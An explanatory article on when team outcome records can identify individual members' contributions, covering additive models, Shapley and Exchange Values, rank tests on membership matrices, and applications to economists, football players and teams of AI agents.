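# When Individual Contributions Cannot Be Identified from Observed Team Compositions

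## The problem of crediting individuals from team results

Many records of joint work give only one result for the whole team, such as the score of a football match, the reception of a paper with four authors, or the success or failure of a task shared by several AI agents. Credit assignment means trying to estimate each member's contribution from these results. How well this can work depends more on which members worked together than on how many results were recorded.

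If two people, A and B, always work together and their results average 10, those results cannot show how much each contributed. A may account for 9 and B for 1, but an even split fits just as well, and so does one in which A contributes 14 and B lowers the total by 4. Observing them a thousand more times would give a very precise average but no information about the split. Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, an econometric study of economists' papers and inventors' patents, notes that the contributions of two workers who always appear together cannot be separated, whether or not other people join them.

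### A small record of four members

We can introduce the vocabulary with an example in which A and B work together four times, once with C and once with D.

| Occasion | A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

A *composition* is the set of members of one team on one occasion, so occasions 1 and 2 share a composition. The *outcome* is the team's single score. *Coverage* means which compositions appear in the data. Four people can form 15 different teams, including teams of one, and this record covers three of them. The *membership matrix* is the block of ones and zeros, with one row per recorded team, one column per individual, and a 1 wherever the individual took part.

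Estimating individual effects from the table requires an assumption about how members' contributions combine. The usual one is the *additive model*, in which a team's expected outcome (its average over endless repetition) is the sum of fixed individual effects. If a, b, c and d are the effects of A, B, C and D, and we ignore luck in the table's averages for now, then a + b = 10, a + b + c = 14 and a + b + d = 17. C's effect is therefore 4 and D's is 7, but the equations give only the sum of A's and B's effects. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves every row's total unchanged, because A and B always appear together.

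The values of 4 for C and 7 for D are correct only if team size itself does not affect the score. Some versions of the additive model include a *baseline*, the part of the outcome that every team of a given size gets regardless of its members. Suppose three people need more coordination than two, and this lowers the score of any team of three by 2 points relative to a team of two. C must then have contributed 6, and D 9, to produce the same scores. The difference between C and D is still 3. The difference between two individuals' effects is called a *contrast*, and it can often be identified when the separate effects cannot. Bonhomme points out that when one player replaces another in a team of five, the change in output gives the difference between the two players but not the effect of either.

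Bonhomme separates individual effects by using people who also work alone. In an example with five workers, workers 3 and 5 each have a solo result, which gives their effects directly. Worker 3 also teamed up with worker 4, so subtracting worker 3's effect gives worker 4's. A team of workers 2, 4 and 5 then gives worker 2's effect, and a team of workers 1 and 2 gives worker 1's. This works only if team size changes output in a known way and people contribute to a team what they show alone. The second assumption is doubtful. *What Drives Team Success?* (2025), which measures players in solo contests and then studies their teams, builds on earlier findings that social skills add to team results beyond proficiency at the task.

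The last term is *interaction*, a part of the outcome that depends on particular members being together rather than on their separate effects. In the table, D never works without A, so D might add 7 to any team, or only 2 plus another 5 whenever A is there. The four rows would be the same in both cases, but the forecasts for a new team of C and D would differ. With no baseline, the additive model predicts 11 and the model with the interaction predicts 6.

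### Unidentified effects and noisy ones

An effect or a contrast is *identified* if only one value for it is consistent with the stated assumptions and the expected outcomes of the observed compositions. This doesn't depend on sample size, because expected outcomes are what an observer would know if luck had averaged out completely.

Luck does not fully average out in a real record, so even an identified quantity can be estimated imprecisely. Suppose each outcome in the table varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2. The contrast between D and C rests on one occasion each, so its standard error is the square root of 4 + 4, or about 2.8. That is nearly as large as the estimate of 3, so C might well be the better of the two. With a hundred occasions each, the standard error falls to about 0.28, leaving little doubt about which is better. A hundred occasions of A and B together likewise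 reduce the standard error of their combined effect, estimated at 10, to 0.2, but A's own effect could still be any number.

More data of the same kind only repeats rows already in the membership matrix. Repeating a row averages out the luck in that equation, but it doesn't add the equation needed to separate A's contribution from B's. *Singular Weighing Designs* (Raghavarao, 1964) describes the same problem in the laboratory, where scientists weigh several objects together and infer the weight of each. Many repeat weighings because they believe repetition improves precision, and some end up with fewer independent weighings than objects.

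A row with a new team composition can separate A's effect from B's. If A and C worked together without B and averaged 10, then (again with no baseline) A's effect would be 6 and B's would be 4. A single such occasion would be enough to estimate the split between A and B, though with noise, and further occasions could make the estimate more precise.

Software does not always show the distinction. Some regression programs stop when the columns of a matrix overlap in this way. Others still return a split, often the equal one, and the user sees two ordinary-looking numbers. A rank test on the membership matrix catches the problem beforehand.

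### Four obstacles

The always-together pair is an extreme case of *missing compositions*. Some compositions are normally missing, since 20 people can form 15,504 different teams of five and no employer will try them all. If the additive model holds, most of these gaps are harmless because a modest number of well-chosen teams can determine every effect. But particular gaps cause problems, such as having no team that includes A but not B.

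Interactions make every gap more serious, because the result of an untried composition may differ from what any sum of effects predicts. They are also common enough to matter. Bonhomme found signs of complementarity, where strong partners gain extra from each other, among both economists and inventors, and called the additive model "only an imperfect tool" for those data.

In some records, only *thin links* connect groups of members. Suppose two offices share no staff except one programmer who spent a month in each. Any comparison between people in different offices depends on that programmer's few results. The comparison is identified, but the estimate may be so imprecise that it is nearly useless. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) describe this problem in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, for firms with only a handful of employees who moved between them. They warn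 that the resulting errors can distort conclusions even in data sets with very many workers and firms.

The remaining obstacle is that assignment can depend on the task. Suppose occasion 4 was an easy job, worth 5 extra points to anybody. D's effect is then 2 rather than 7, and if D's manager always sends D to easy jobs, a longer record will repeat the error and make the wrong estimate look more precise. Bonhomme's method allows strong workers to seek out strong partners, but it assumes that who joins a team is unrelated to the luck or difficulty particular to that team's work. This assumption can fail if, for instance, people know in advance that a project is promising.

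That assumption needs checking case by case, since people mostly have reasons for choosing their teams. *Team Stability* (Badev, 2026) models how 449 economists at the US Federal Reserve Board formed teams for 1,918 research papers. In simulations with the fitted model, raising the economists' policy workload from the lowest to the highest level in the data increased the share of research participations that took place in teams from 41% to 52%. Team compositions therefore differ between busy and quiet years, so a comparison of solo and joint papers is partly a comparison of years. Of the four obstacles, only thin links can be overcome with more data of the same kind.

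### Where the question arose

Statisticians first studied this problem as one of weighing objects. *Combinatorial Patterns of D-Optimal Weighing Designs Using a Spring Balance* (Pena Pardo and Sarkar, 2021) traces it to an experiment Yates introduced in 1935 and Hotelling's precise formulation in 1944. In the paper's classroom version, a teacher brings four books, and each student picks four of the 15 possible subsets and receives each subset's weight with random error added.

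A student who weighs AB, ABC, ABD and ABCD has four readings for four unknown weights but still cannot find the weight of A. Books A and B are always on the scale together, and the fourth reading can be calculated from the other three (ABC plus ABD minus AB). A student who weighs ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD can find the weight of every book. Each book is on the scale three times, so the sum of the four readings divided by three is the total weight, and subtracting the ABC reading from that total gives the weight of D.

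Books are an easy case because their weights add, whereas the contributions of team members are not guaranteed to. *The Factorial Approach to the Weighing Problem* (Kempthorne, 1948) treats weighing as a factorial experiment, in which an experimenter varies several factors at once, and points out that such designs give useful results only under limited conditions.

Labor economists reached similar equations by studying wages. In 1999 Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis proposed treating the logarithm of a wage as the sum of a worker's effect and a firm's effect. As Bonhomme and his co-authors explain, if a firm never loses or hires anybody during the record, nobody can tell whether it pays well or employs people who would earn well anywhere. Workers who change firms make it possible to separate the two effects. In a German application by Card, Heining and Kline, the additive assumption lets the model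 predict what each of 16 million workers would earn at each of 1.5 million establishments, although any given worker has worked at very few of them. Wage data are easier to use than team data in one respect, because every worker has a separate wage, whereas a team's members share one outcome.

In sport the same idea is called plus-minus, a family of ratings that credit players with how the team fares while they are playing. These ratings are an appealing alternative to counting goals, assists and duels won. Such counts are easy to make, but Müller and Upmann (2022) object in *Eigenvalue productivity* that each one credits a single player with something that teammates helped to produce.

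Game theorists treated the problem as one of fair division, in which several parties gain by cooperating and each wants a share that reflects what it added. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution, the Shapley value, averages what a member adds over all the orders in which the full group could assemble. Müller and Upmann consider it inapplicable to most team records because it requires the output of every possible coalition, and an observer usually has the output of only one. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) recounts how the economists Alchian and Demsetz applied the problem to firms. They argued that when joint output cannot be divided among the inputs, and nobody can fully observe who did what, each member has a reason to slack and let the others bear the loss.

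### Records of AI agents

Teams of AI agents produce plenty of records, and many of these resemble the opening example. A developer who runs the same planning agent with the same coding agent on every task has recorded only A and B together, perhaps several thousand times. The developer may want to imitate the better agent, retrain the worse one, or find out which of them caused a failure. Each of these tasks requires information about an individual agent, but the log contains only the pair's joint outcomes.

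Crediting individuals correctly can bring a large gain. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) trained AI agents to imitate recorded behavior when the records carried one score per group. One experiment used a two-player cooking game and 100 simulated agents, a quarter of them built to play against their partners. Imitating all the agents gave an average score of 41, imitating only the high-scoring groups gave 65, and imitating only the agents with a high individual contribution gave 104. The paper measured individual contribution by the Exchange Value, an average over replacements. In a second kitchen layout, selecting individuals had no clear advantage. It scored 12.4 and selecting groups scored 14.6, a difference within the spread between runs.

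Selection of this kind requires records that distinguish the members' contributions. If two agents appear only once, and in the same group, Franzmeyer and colleagues give them equal credit because no better rule is available. Under this convention, if one agent is a saboteur and the other is good, the developer will either copy both or discard both. Retraining carries the same risk, because an agent that shares the reward for its partner's good work will learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time.

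Assigning blame requires even more care than assigning credit. Franzmeyer and colleagues warn against building such contribution scores into any system that judges the individuals behind the data, by which they meant people. Blaming the wrong AI agent may do only practical harm, but that harm is real. If a developer replaces the coding agent when the planner was at fault, the fault stays in the system.

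The way participants are labeled can also ruin an otherwise informative record. Franzmeyer and colleagues discuss data sets that give every participant a new identifier on each occasion, so that one agent in fifty teams looks like fifty agents in one team each. Every column of the membership matrix then contains a single 1, so teammates' contributions can't be separated, and outcomes alone only allow credit to be assigned to whole groups. The same problem arises when a log identifies each agent by run rather than by model, version and instructions. The developer of an AI team can repair the record by running the same task again with B replaced, which few employers can do.

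## Choosing which contribution to measure

Rerunning a task with agent B replaced shows how much better or worse the team does with B than with that particular substitute. Removing B without a substitute may give a different answer, and neither result determines how much of the team's score to credit to B. People call all three "contributions", but measuring them requires different data, so it helps to decide which one matters before looking at coverage.

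We can write them all in terms of *coalition values*. The coalition value v(S) is the expected outcome of a team with the set of members S, whether or not that team appears in the record. For example, v(AB) is what A and B would obtain together on average, and v(N) is what the full group N of n individuals would obtain on average. A team with no members obtains 0.

### Contributions to a particular team

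With aᵢ for the fixed effect of member i, the additive model becomes

v(S) = the sum of aᵢ over the members of S.

Ten well-chosen compositions can then be enough for ten people. If the model doesn't hold, there is no such thing as A's effect.

A contrast with a replacement does not need the additive model. If the teammates T stay and only one place changes hands, the team does better with i than with j by

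v(T + i) − v(T + j).

Comparing two members alongside the same teammates takes two compositions. In the previous section's four-member record, a team with A and B does better by 3 with D than with C. Without the additive model, D could still be the worse choice for every other team.

The *leave-one-out loss* is the drop in the outcome when member i leaves a team T and nobody takes over:

v(T) − v(T − i).

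Leave-one-out loss also requires only two compositions, but they differ in size, and many records contain only one size. The measure can also be misleading when members duplicate each other. If two agents check a program for errors and either would find them all, removing one changes nothing, so each has a loss of zero, even though removing both would leave the errors undetected. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) discuss this failure in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, and Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, encountered it on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks. Two of their agents had the same role, and the second added nothing once the first was present. The leave-one-out loss was near zero for most of the team.

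The loss also depends on what "leaving" means. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the strategy game StarCraft II and measured an agent's contribution by replacing its action with a default one. A different default would give a different loss. They could do this for any subset of agents because a trained network predicted the score for every combination of actions. Records of real teams don't include such predictions.

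Instead of running the smaller team, some developers ask a language model to predict how it would have done. Lu and colleagues compared such predictions with real runs on crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

A deeper objection applies to all of these formulas when the members are AI agents in a workflow. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same set of agents can perform differently depending on who acts first and who reads whose messages. The value v(S) is therefore well defined only after the developer has fixed the order and the rules for absent agents.

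### The Shapley value

The Shapley value of member i, the average of what i adds over all orders of arrival, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

*Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) presents the Shapley value as a way to reward team members fairly. The members' shares add up to v(N), the value of the full team. Two members who would add the same to every coalition get the same share, and a member who never adds anything gets nothing. If the team takes on two tasks, each member's share of the combined result is the sum of their shares for the separate tasks. The Shapley value is the only rule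 with all of these properties.

*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) regroups the Shapley formula so that each coalition value appears once. In a group of n members, let C(n, k) be the number of coalitions of size k. A coalition of that size has weight 1/[k × C(n, k)] in the Shapley value of each of its members and −1/[(n − k) × C(n, k)] in that of everybody else. The full group has weight 1/n. None of these weights is zero, so computing the Shapley value requires the outcome of every non-empty coalition. For 10 members, that is 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023 values, including the 10 solo values and the value of all 10 together.

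If even one coalition's value is missing and nothing restricts what it might be, the Shapley value is not identified. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) likewise states that the formula is not defined when only some of the possible coalitions are available. One missing value may matter little in practice. In a team of 10, a trio's value has weight 1/360 in each of its members' Shapley values, so if it lies between 0 and 100, the uncertainty changes a Shapley value by less than 0.3. But a record of only the 120 possible trios leaves 903 values missing.

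Comparing two members is only somewhat easier. Coalitions that contain both members, or neither, have the same weight in each Shapley value, so they cancel in the difference. The difference still depends on the coalitions that contain exactly one of the two, and a team of 10 has 512 of these.

Assumptions about how members interact can greatly reduce the data required. Yan and colleagues show that if interactions involve at most k members at a time, data on all teams of k different sizes identify every coalition value, provided each size is at least k and smaller than the full group. For example, if 10 people interact only in pairs, data on all 45 pairs and 120 trios are sufficient. With fewer than k sizes, the data do not always identify the values, so data on teams of a single size may not be enough.

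### The Exchange Value

Many settings permit only one team size, or a few. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the example of football, where nobody observes a team of 12. Every term in the Shapley formula compares a group with the same group plus one member, so none of the terms can be calculated from data that contain only teams of 11. Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed the Exchange Value because it compares only groups of equal size.

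To compute it for member i, line up the other n − 1 members at random and take the first m as a team. Then replace the last person taken with i. The change in value is

v(first m − 1 members + i) − v(first m members).

The Exchange Value is the average of this change over all line-ups and all permitted team sizes. If the only permitted size is m, it reduces to

EVᵢ = average value of all teams of size m with i − average value of all teams of size m without i.

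Ten people can form 36 trios that include A and 84 that don't. A's Exchange Value for teams of three gives each trio with A a weight of 1/36 and each trio without A a weight of −1/84. No trio has zero weight, so without further assumptions we need the values of all 120. That is a lot of teams, but it is about a ninth of the number the Shapley value requires, and nobody has to work alone or in a group of ten.

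Exchange Values sum to zero across the group. They measure whether a member is better or worse than the others, so a helpful member gets a negative value if the others are more helpful. Under the additive model, A's Exchange Value is A's effect minus the average effect of the other members. In a group of n, differences between Exchange Values therefore overstate differences between members' effects by a factor of n/(n − 1). If A's effect is 9 points above B's in a group of ten, their Exchange Values differ by 10.

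If every size from 1 to n − 1 is permitted, the two measures are closely related:

EV = n/(n − 1) × (Shapley value − v(N)/n).

The correction v(N)/n is the same for every member, so the two measures rank members identically. The relation does not hold for an Exchange Value computed from a single team size, the kind most records can support.

### One record, two opposite rankings

Suppose three people have worked only in pairs, with expected outcomes AB = 10, AC = 8 and BC = 6. The Exchange Values for teams of two can be calculated from these outcomes. A's teams average 9 and the team without A has an expected outcome of 6, so A's value is 3. B's teams average 8 and the team without B also has 8, so B's value is 0. C's teams average 7 and the team without C has 10, so C's value is −3.

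The Shapley values also depend on what each person would achieve alone and what all three would achieve together. Suppose the trio's value is 12. If the solo values are 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, every team's value is the sum of its members' solo values. Each person then adds their solo value regardless of the order in which people join, so the Shapley values are 6, 4 and 2.

Now suppose the solo values are 0, 4 and 8. Three people can arrive in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 0 each time. When A arrives after B alone, the outcome rises from 4 to 10, so A adds 6. When A arrives after C alone, the outcome stays at 8, so A adds 0. A comes last in the other two orders and adds 6 each time. A's total is 18, an average of 3. The same calculation for B gives 4 + 4 + 10 − 2 + 4 + 4 = 24, an average of 4. For C it gives 8 + 8 + 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 30, an average of 5.

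| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, solo values 6, 4, 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Shapley value, solo values 0, 4, 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exchange Value for pairs, either case | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Leave-one-out loss from ABC, either case | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The ranking by Shapley value reverses, yet the three recorded pairs are the same in both cases. Working out the difference between A and C shows why:

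φ_A − φ_C = ½ [v(A) − v(C)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(BC)] = ½ [v(A) − v(C)] + 2.

The observed pairs contribute a fixed 2 to A's lead over C in Shapley value, and the rest of the gap depends on their solo values. C overtakes A once C's solo value exceeds A's by more than 4. Observing the trio doesn't help rank them, because v(ABC) adds the same amount to everybody's Shapley value. Assuming that only pairs interact doesn't help either, because the reversed case fits that assumption. It is a case where A and B together produce 6 more than the sum of their solo values, B and C produce 6 less, and A and C have no effect on each other.

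Both rankings are valid. In the reversed case, C does the best of the three alone and gains little from working with others, while A is useless alone but improves B's work. Someone staffing pairs should want A, but someone dividing the proceeds of all three may think C deserves the most, because C could have earned 8 alone.

If pairs are the only teams that can exist, the disagreement disappears. Hernández-Lamoneda and Sánchez-Sánchez (2010), in *Rankings and values for team games*, study games in which only coalitions of one given size can have a nonzero value, and prove that such games have essentially one ranking of the players. Setting the solo values and the trio's value to zero in the example gives Shapley values of 1, 0 and −1, in the same order as the Exchange Values. Assuming that only pairs can exist makes sense only where a lone worker would produce nothing, or where nobody cares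 what one would produce.

### What a sample of teams can teach

A record with gaps can still give a usable estimate if the teams were chosen at random. Suppose a lottery picks 40 of the 120 trios. About 12 of them will include A, and these are a random sample of the 36 possible trios with A, so in expectation their average equals the average for all 36. The same is true of the trios without A, and therefore of the difference between the two averages, which is A's Exchange Value. Franzmeyer and colleagues accordingly note that sampling groups uniformly at random gives an unbiased estimate.

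The 80 untried trios remain unknown, but because a lottery picks which trios to try, the tried ones can represent them. The error shrinks as the lottery draws new trios, but not as it repeats old ones. The Shapley value can also be estimated from a sample. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* gives an unbiased estimate from a uniform random sample of coalitions, scaled up by the ratio of possible coalitions to sampled ones, if the full group's value is also known.

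Teams in ordinary records are not chosen at random. Suppose the additive model holds for ten people, and D and E each have an effect of 5 while everyone else, including A, has an effect of 2. If A's manager always puts A with D and E, A's teams average 12. Randomly chosen trios without A average 8, so A appears to be worth 4 more than a typical replacement. But the average across all 36 possible trios with A is 7.33, so A's true Exchange Value is 7.33 − 8 = −0.67.

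Cefis, Metulini and Carpita (2026), in *A Model-Based Restricted Shapley Value to Measure the Players' Contribution*, show how far a real record can be from a random sample. They studied the Italian football club AC Milan's moves that ended in a shot in the 2022/23 season, treating the players who took part in each move as a coalition. The 18 outfield players they selected could form 199,139 coalitions of up to ten players, but only 431 occurred. Coalitions of two to six players made up 70% of those that occurred but only 16% of the possible ones. They therefore use a restricted Shapley value, which averages only over coalitions compatible with the observed moves. The resulting shares need not add up to the team's total, and they describe a player's contribution to the way this coach had the team play.

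*Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) examines what can be learned about Shapley values from sampled coalitions when the learner cannot choose which coalitions to see. The paper is about costs, such as the battery power that several phone apps use together, but the same mathematics applies to team outcomes. "Learnable" here means learnable from a number of samples that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the group.

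If the sampling first picks a team size, with every size equally likely, and then a random team of that size, person i's Shapley value can be learned to any desired accuracy. The estimate combines the average outcomes with and without i at each team size. If a coin toss instead decides whether to include each person, nearly all teams drawn from 40 people have between 10 and 30 members. The Shapley value gives each team size the same total weight, so much of it depends on teams that almost never occur.

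Estimating contributions from coin-toss samples requires an assumption about the missing teams. Balkanski and colleagues assume that adding a member never lowers a team's value, and that members add less as the team grows, but not too much less. Someone who joins all the others must still add at least 1 − κ times what they would achieve alone, where κ is the curvature. The Shapley value can then be learned to within a factor of about √(1 − κ), and they prove that no method can do better. With a curvature of 0.75, the factor is about one half, so a true value of 10 could be estimated as anything from about 5 to 20.

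Without a limit on curvature, no fixed factor is achievable. The proof uses an example like this one. Suppose 40 people are split into two groups of 20. A team gains 1 point if it includes anybody from one group and 100 points if it includes anybody from the other. If a coin toss decides whether each person joins a team, the team will include people from both groups in all but about two cases in a million, so the record is a long list of 101s. Each member of the valuable group has a Shapley value of 5 and each of the others 0.05, but we can't tell from the record which group is which. A model that predicts 101 for every new team will nearly always be right, so good predictions for typical teams are no evidence that the credit assigned to individuals is right.

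Balkanski and colleagues also offer a substitute that can be learned from any sample, the *data-dependent Shapley value*. It splits each outcome equally among the members present and averages each member's shares over all recorded occasions, counting 0 when the member was absent. If AB, AC and BC in the example above are equally frequent, A gets 3, B gets 2.67 and C gets 2.33. But if BC accounts for 80% of occasions and the other pairs for 10% each, A gets 0.9, B gets 2.9 and C gets 2.8, even though nobody's ability has changed. A member's value depends largely on how often they are present. Two members who always appear together get equal values by definition, so the measure cannot be used to tell which of them is better.

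### Matching the quantity to the decision

| Decision about member i | Quantity | Compositions needed without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace i with a known candidate | Contrast in the current team | The current team, and the same team with the candidate in i's place |
| Remove i and leave the place empty | Leave-one-out loss | The current team, and the same team without i |
| Pay i a share of the full group's result | Shapley value | All coalitions of all sizes |
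| Imitate i, or recruit i for unknown teams | Exchange Value | All teams of the permitted sizes |
| Blame i for one failure | Effect of replacing i in that case | The failed run, and reruns with i replaced |

Lu and colleagues have direct evidence that the measured contribution should match the planned intervention. They wanted to know which agent's instructions to improve in teams of AI agents. Picking the agent whose removal mattered most, by Shapley value, led to an average success rate of 44.2% across four benchmarks. Picking the agent whose improved instructions helped most led to 48.0% when they tried the new instructions on one agent at a time, and 49.1% when they computed a full Shapley value for the change. Measuring the effect of new instructions instead of removal thus added about 4 percentage points, while the full Shapley calculation added about 1 more and required far more computation.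 Removal tends to single out a coordinating agent because the team collapses without one, but that agent's instructions may not have room for improvement.

Leave-one-out is often good enough for ranking. Across the kinds of change that Lu and colleagues tried, its rankings had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with Shapley rankings, and it used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens (units of text processed) than the methods that try many coalitions. With the duplicate agents on WorkBench, however, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. A developer who suspects that two agents are duplicates should test removing both together.

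The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of formula. Lu and colleagues studied a team of AI agents for medical consultations and found that the agents' ranking by diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by ethical reasoning. Replacing the underlying model of three agents that scored badly on ethics raised the team's ethics score by 4 percentage points while preserving its accuracy. Removing the three agents ranked as the best candidates for removal lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

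Pay is the hardest case because the shares have to add up to the total paid. Exchange Values add up to zero, so they can rank people for a bonus but cannot divide a payment among them. An employer whose teams are all the same size lacks the data to compute the ordinary Shapley value, so it has to choose a convention, such as equal shares, and be open that the choice is a convention.

For imitation, only the ranking of agents matters. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an agent to imitate those whose Exchange Value exceeded a threshold, set between the top half and the top tenth depending on how much data they had. They then filled every place in the new team with copies of the trained agent. Exchange Value describes an agent's contribution to a mixed group, so a specialist could score highly even if a team made up entirely of its copies would perform poorly.

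Except for the rerun, every quantity in this section is an average over occasions, so it doesn't measure blame for a single failure. For example, the agent with the best Exchange Value in the group may still have caused a particular crash.

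## Testing whether the recorded teams identify additive contributions

The additive model greatly reduces the number of compositions that a record must contain. It is hard to judge by eye whether a particular set of teams is sufficient, but a short calculation on the membership matrix can determine this. The calculation uses no outcomes, so a developer can run it before any team starts work.

### The rank test

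Under the additive model, each recorded team gives one equation. An effect or contrast is identified exactly when we can isolate it by multiplying these equations by numbers and adding the results. In the four-member record at the start, for example, subtracting the equation for AB from the equation for ABC leaves only C's effect.

The same subtraction on the rows of the membership matrix leaves a row with 1 for C and 0 for everybody else, which is C's *unit vector*. The *row space* contains every row that can be produced by scaling and adding the matrix's rows. An individual's effect is identified exactly when their unit vector lies in the row space. The same test applies to the contrast between D and C, using a row with 1 for D, −1 for C and 0 for everybody else.

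If the target row lies outside the row space, some change to the individual effects alters the target but leaves every recorded team's total the same. A list of changes that leaves every total the same is a *null vector*, and the null vectors together form the *null space*. In the four-member record, every null vector is a multiple of (1, −1, 0, 0), which raises A's effect and lowers B's by the same amount.

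In practice the test takes five steps:

1. Build the membership matrix. One row per distinct composition is enough, since repeated rows add nothing to the row space.
2. Add a column for anything else that the model leaves unknown, such as a baseline for teams of a given size or the difficulty of a type of task.
3. Write the effect or contrast of interest as a target row, with 0 in the added columns.
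4. Compute the rank of the matrix, which is the number of its rows that are not combinations of the others. Then append the target row and compute the rank again. If the rank stays the same, the target is identified.
5. If the rank rises, compute the null space to find out who is confounded with whom.

An individual's effect is identified if their entry is 0 in every null vector. If two individuals have equal entries in every null vector, the difference between their effects is identified even if the separate effects are not, because both effects can only shift by the same amount. If their entries are always opposite, as for A and B, only the sum of their effects is identified.

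To identify every effect, the rank must equal the number of individuals, so n people require at least n different compositions. Vojnović and Wang (2026), in *On maximum likelihood estimation in the β-model for random hypergraphs*, show that if teams are picked at random, the threshold for full rank is about (n/k) × ln n teams for large n and a fixed team size k. A thousand people in teams of five would need about 1,400 random teams, out of some 8 trillion possible. Above the threshold, when the rank still falls short, the usual reason is that somebody was never picked. With 1,400 random teams, about one person on average is still missing from the record, but with 2,800 the chance that anybody is missing is below one in a thousand. If colleagues choose each other, or a scheduler always sends out the same pairs, reaching full rank can take many more teams than random selection would, and may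 never happen.

The same test applies when outcomes are only successes and failures, as in many logs of AI agents. Vojnović and Wang let the members' effects add up to the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The likelihood, which measures how well a set of effects fits the data, is then constant along every null vector. Full rank rules out ties between sets of effects but does not guarantee finite estimates. If every team with a certain agent succeeded, the fit keeps improving as that agent's effect grows, so no finite estimate fits best. A developer who gets an implausibly large effect from such a log should check for an agent that has never failed or never succeeded before suspecting poor coverage of teams.

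### Five workers and a missing solo result

Bonhomme's example with five workers, in which two solo results unlocked the other effects one after another, has this membership matrix:

| Team | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

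The rank is 5, so every effect is identified. If the letters also stand for the teams' expected outcomes, worker 1's effect is P − Q + R + S − T. Worker 1 appears in only one team and never works with workers 3 or 5, but the formula uses all five outcomes.

If worker 3's solo result, T, is missing, the rank falls to 4 and every null vector is a multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1, 0). Only worker 5's individual effect is still identified. Workers 2 and 3 can still be compared with each other, as can workers 1 and 4, because each pair has equal entries in the null vector. This holds even though neither pair ever worked together. The contrast between workers 2 and 3 equals Q − R − S, and the contrast between workers 1 and 4 equals P − Q + S.

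Bonhomme's own condition checks each worker with a single formula. Let B be the membership matrix after multiplying each row by a known scaling factor for the team's size. Worker i's effect is identified if and only if

(I − B′(B′)†) eᵢ = 0,

where eᵢ is the worker's unit vector, I is the identity matrix, the prime swaps rows and columns, and the dagger marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The product B′(B′)† finds the point in the row space closest to eᵢ, and the formula subtracts that point from eᵢ. If nothing remains, eᵢ was in the row space to begin with.

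With T missing and all scaling factors equal to 1, worker 5's remainder is zero and worker 1's is (¼, −¼, −¼, ¼, 0). A nonzero remainder is itself a null vector, so its nonzero entries show which workers' effects cannot be separated from worker 1's. Computers leave tiny rounding errors in place of exact zeros, so the user has to set a tolerance below which a remainder counts as zero.

The condition assumes that the scaling factors, which describe how team size changes output, are known. The five teams cannot be used to estimate these factors because all five equations are needed to solve for the five worker effects, and Bonhomme notes that the factors are not identified in this example. Estimating them requires more teams than workers, with the teams composed in a suitable pattern.

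### Pruning a record

Economists often want a set of people whose effects are all identified, together with the teams those people formed. Bonhomme obtains one by repeating two steps until nothing changes:

1. Keep only the workers who meet the condition.
2. Keep only the teams made up entirely of those workers.

The repetition matters because removing a team can also remove the evidence about a member who had passed. Suppose we add a team of C and E to the four-member record. In the first round, A and B fail the condition. C, D and E pass, since C's effect comes from comparing ABC with AB, and E's follows from C's. The algorithm then removes AB, ABC and ABD because they contain members who failed, which leaves only CE. In the second round, C's effect can't be separated from E's and D is in no remaining team, so all three fail and the algorithm ends with no members.

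Pruning is therefore stricter than the rank test. C's effect was identified in the full record, so someone interested just in C needs only the rank test. Pruning suits Bonhomme's purpose of dividing the variation in output between differences in ability and the way people sort into teams, because that division requires the effect of every member of every team.

Bonhomme applied the algorithm to economists who published between 1995 and 1999.

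| Economists included | Before pruning | After pruning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five articles | 6,509 | 6,479 | 99.5% |
| At least two articles | 24,555 | 23,498 | 95.7% |
| No minimum | 62,615 | 44,852 | 71.6% |

Prolific economists pass so often largely because they also publish alone. Of the 6,509 in the top row, 6,194 had at least one solo article. But two people whose only article is the one they wrote together can never pass. The 99.5% applies only to the roughly one in ten economists who met the five-article minimum. Pruning the full list is also more likely to remove economists who write rarely and always with others, so an average over those who remain may be wrong for the profession as a whole.

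### One team size and an unknown baseline

If all teams have k members and the baseline is unknown, no individual effect can be identified, however many compositions the record covers. This is the case in a football league, where every team has eleven players and nobody knows what eleven players of zero ability would score. Bonhomme's data, by contrast, include solo articles, which provide a second team size and a natural baseline.

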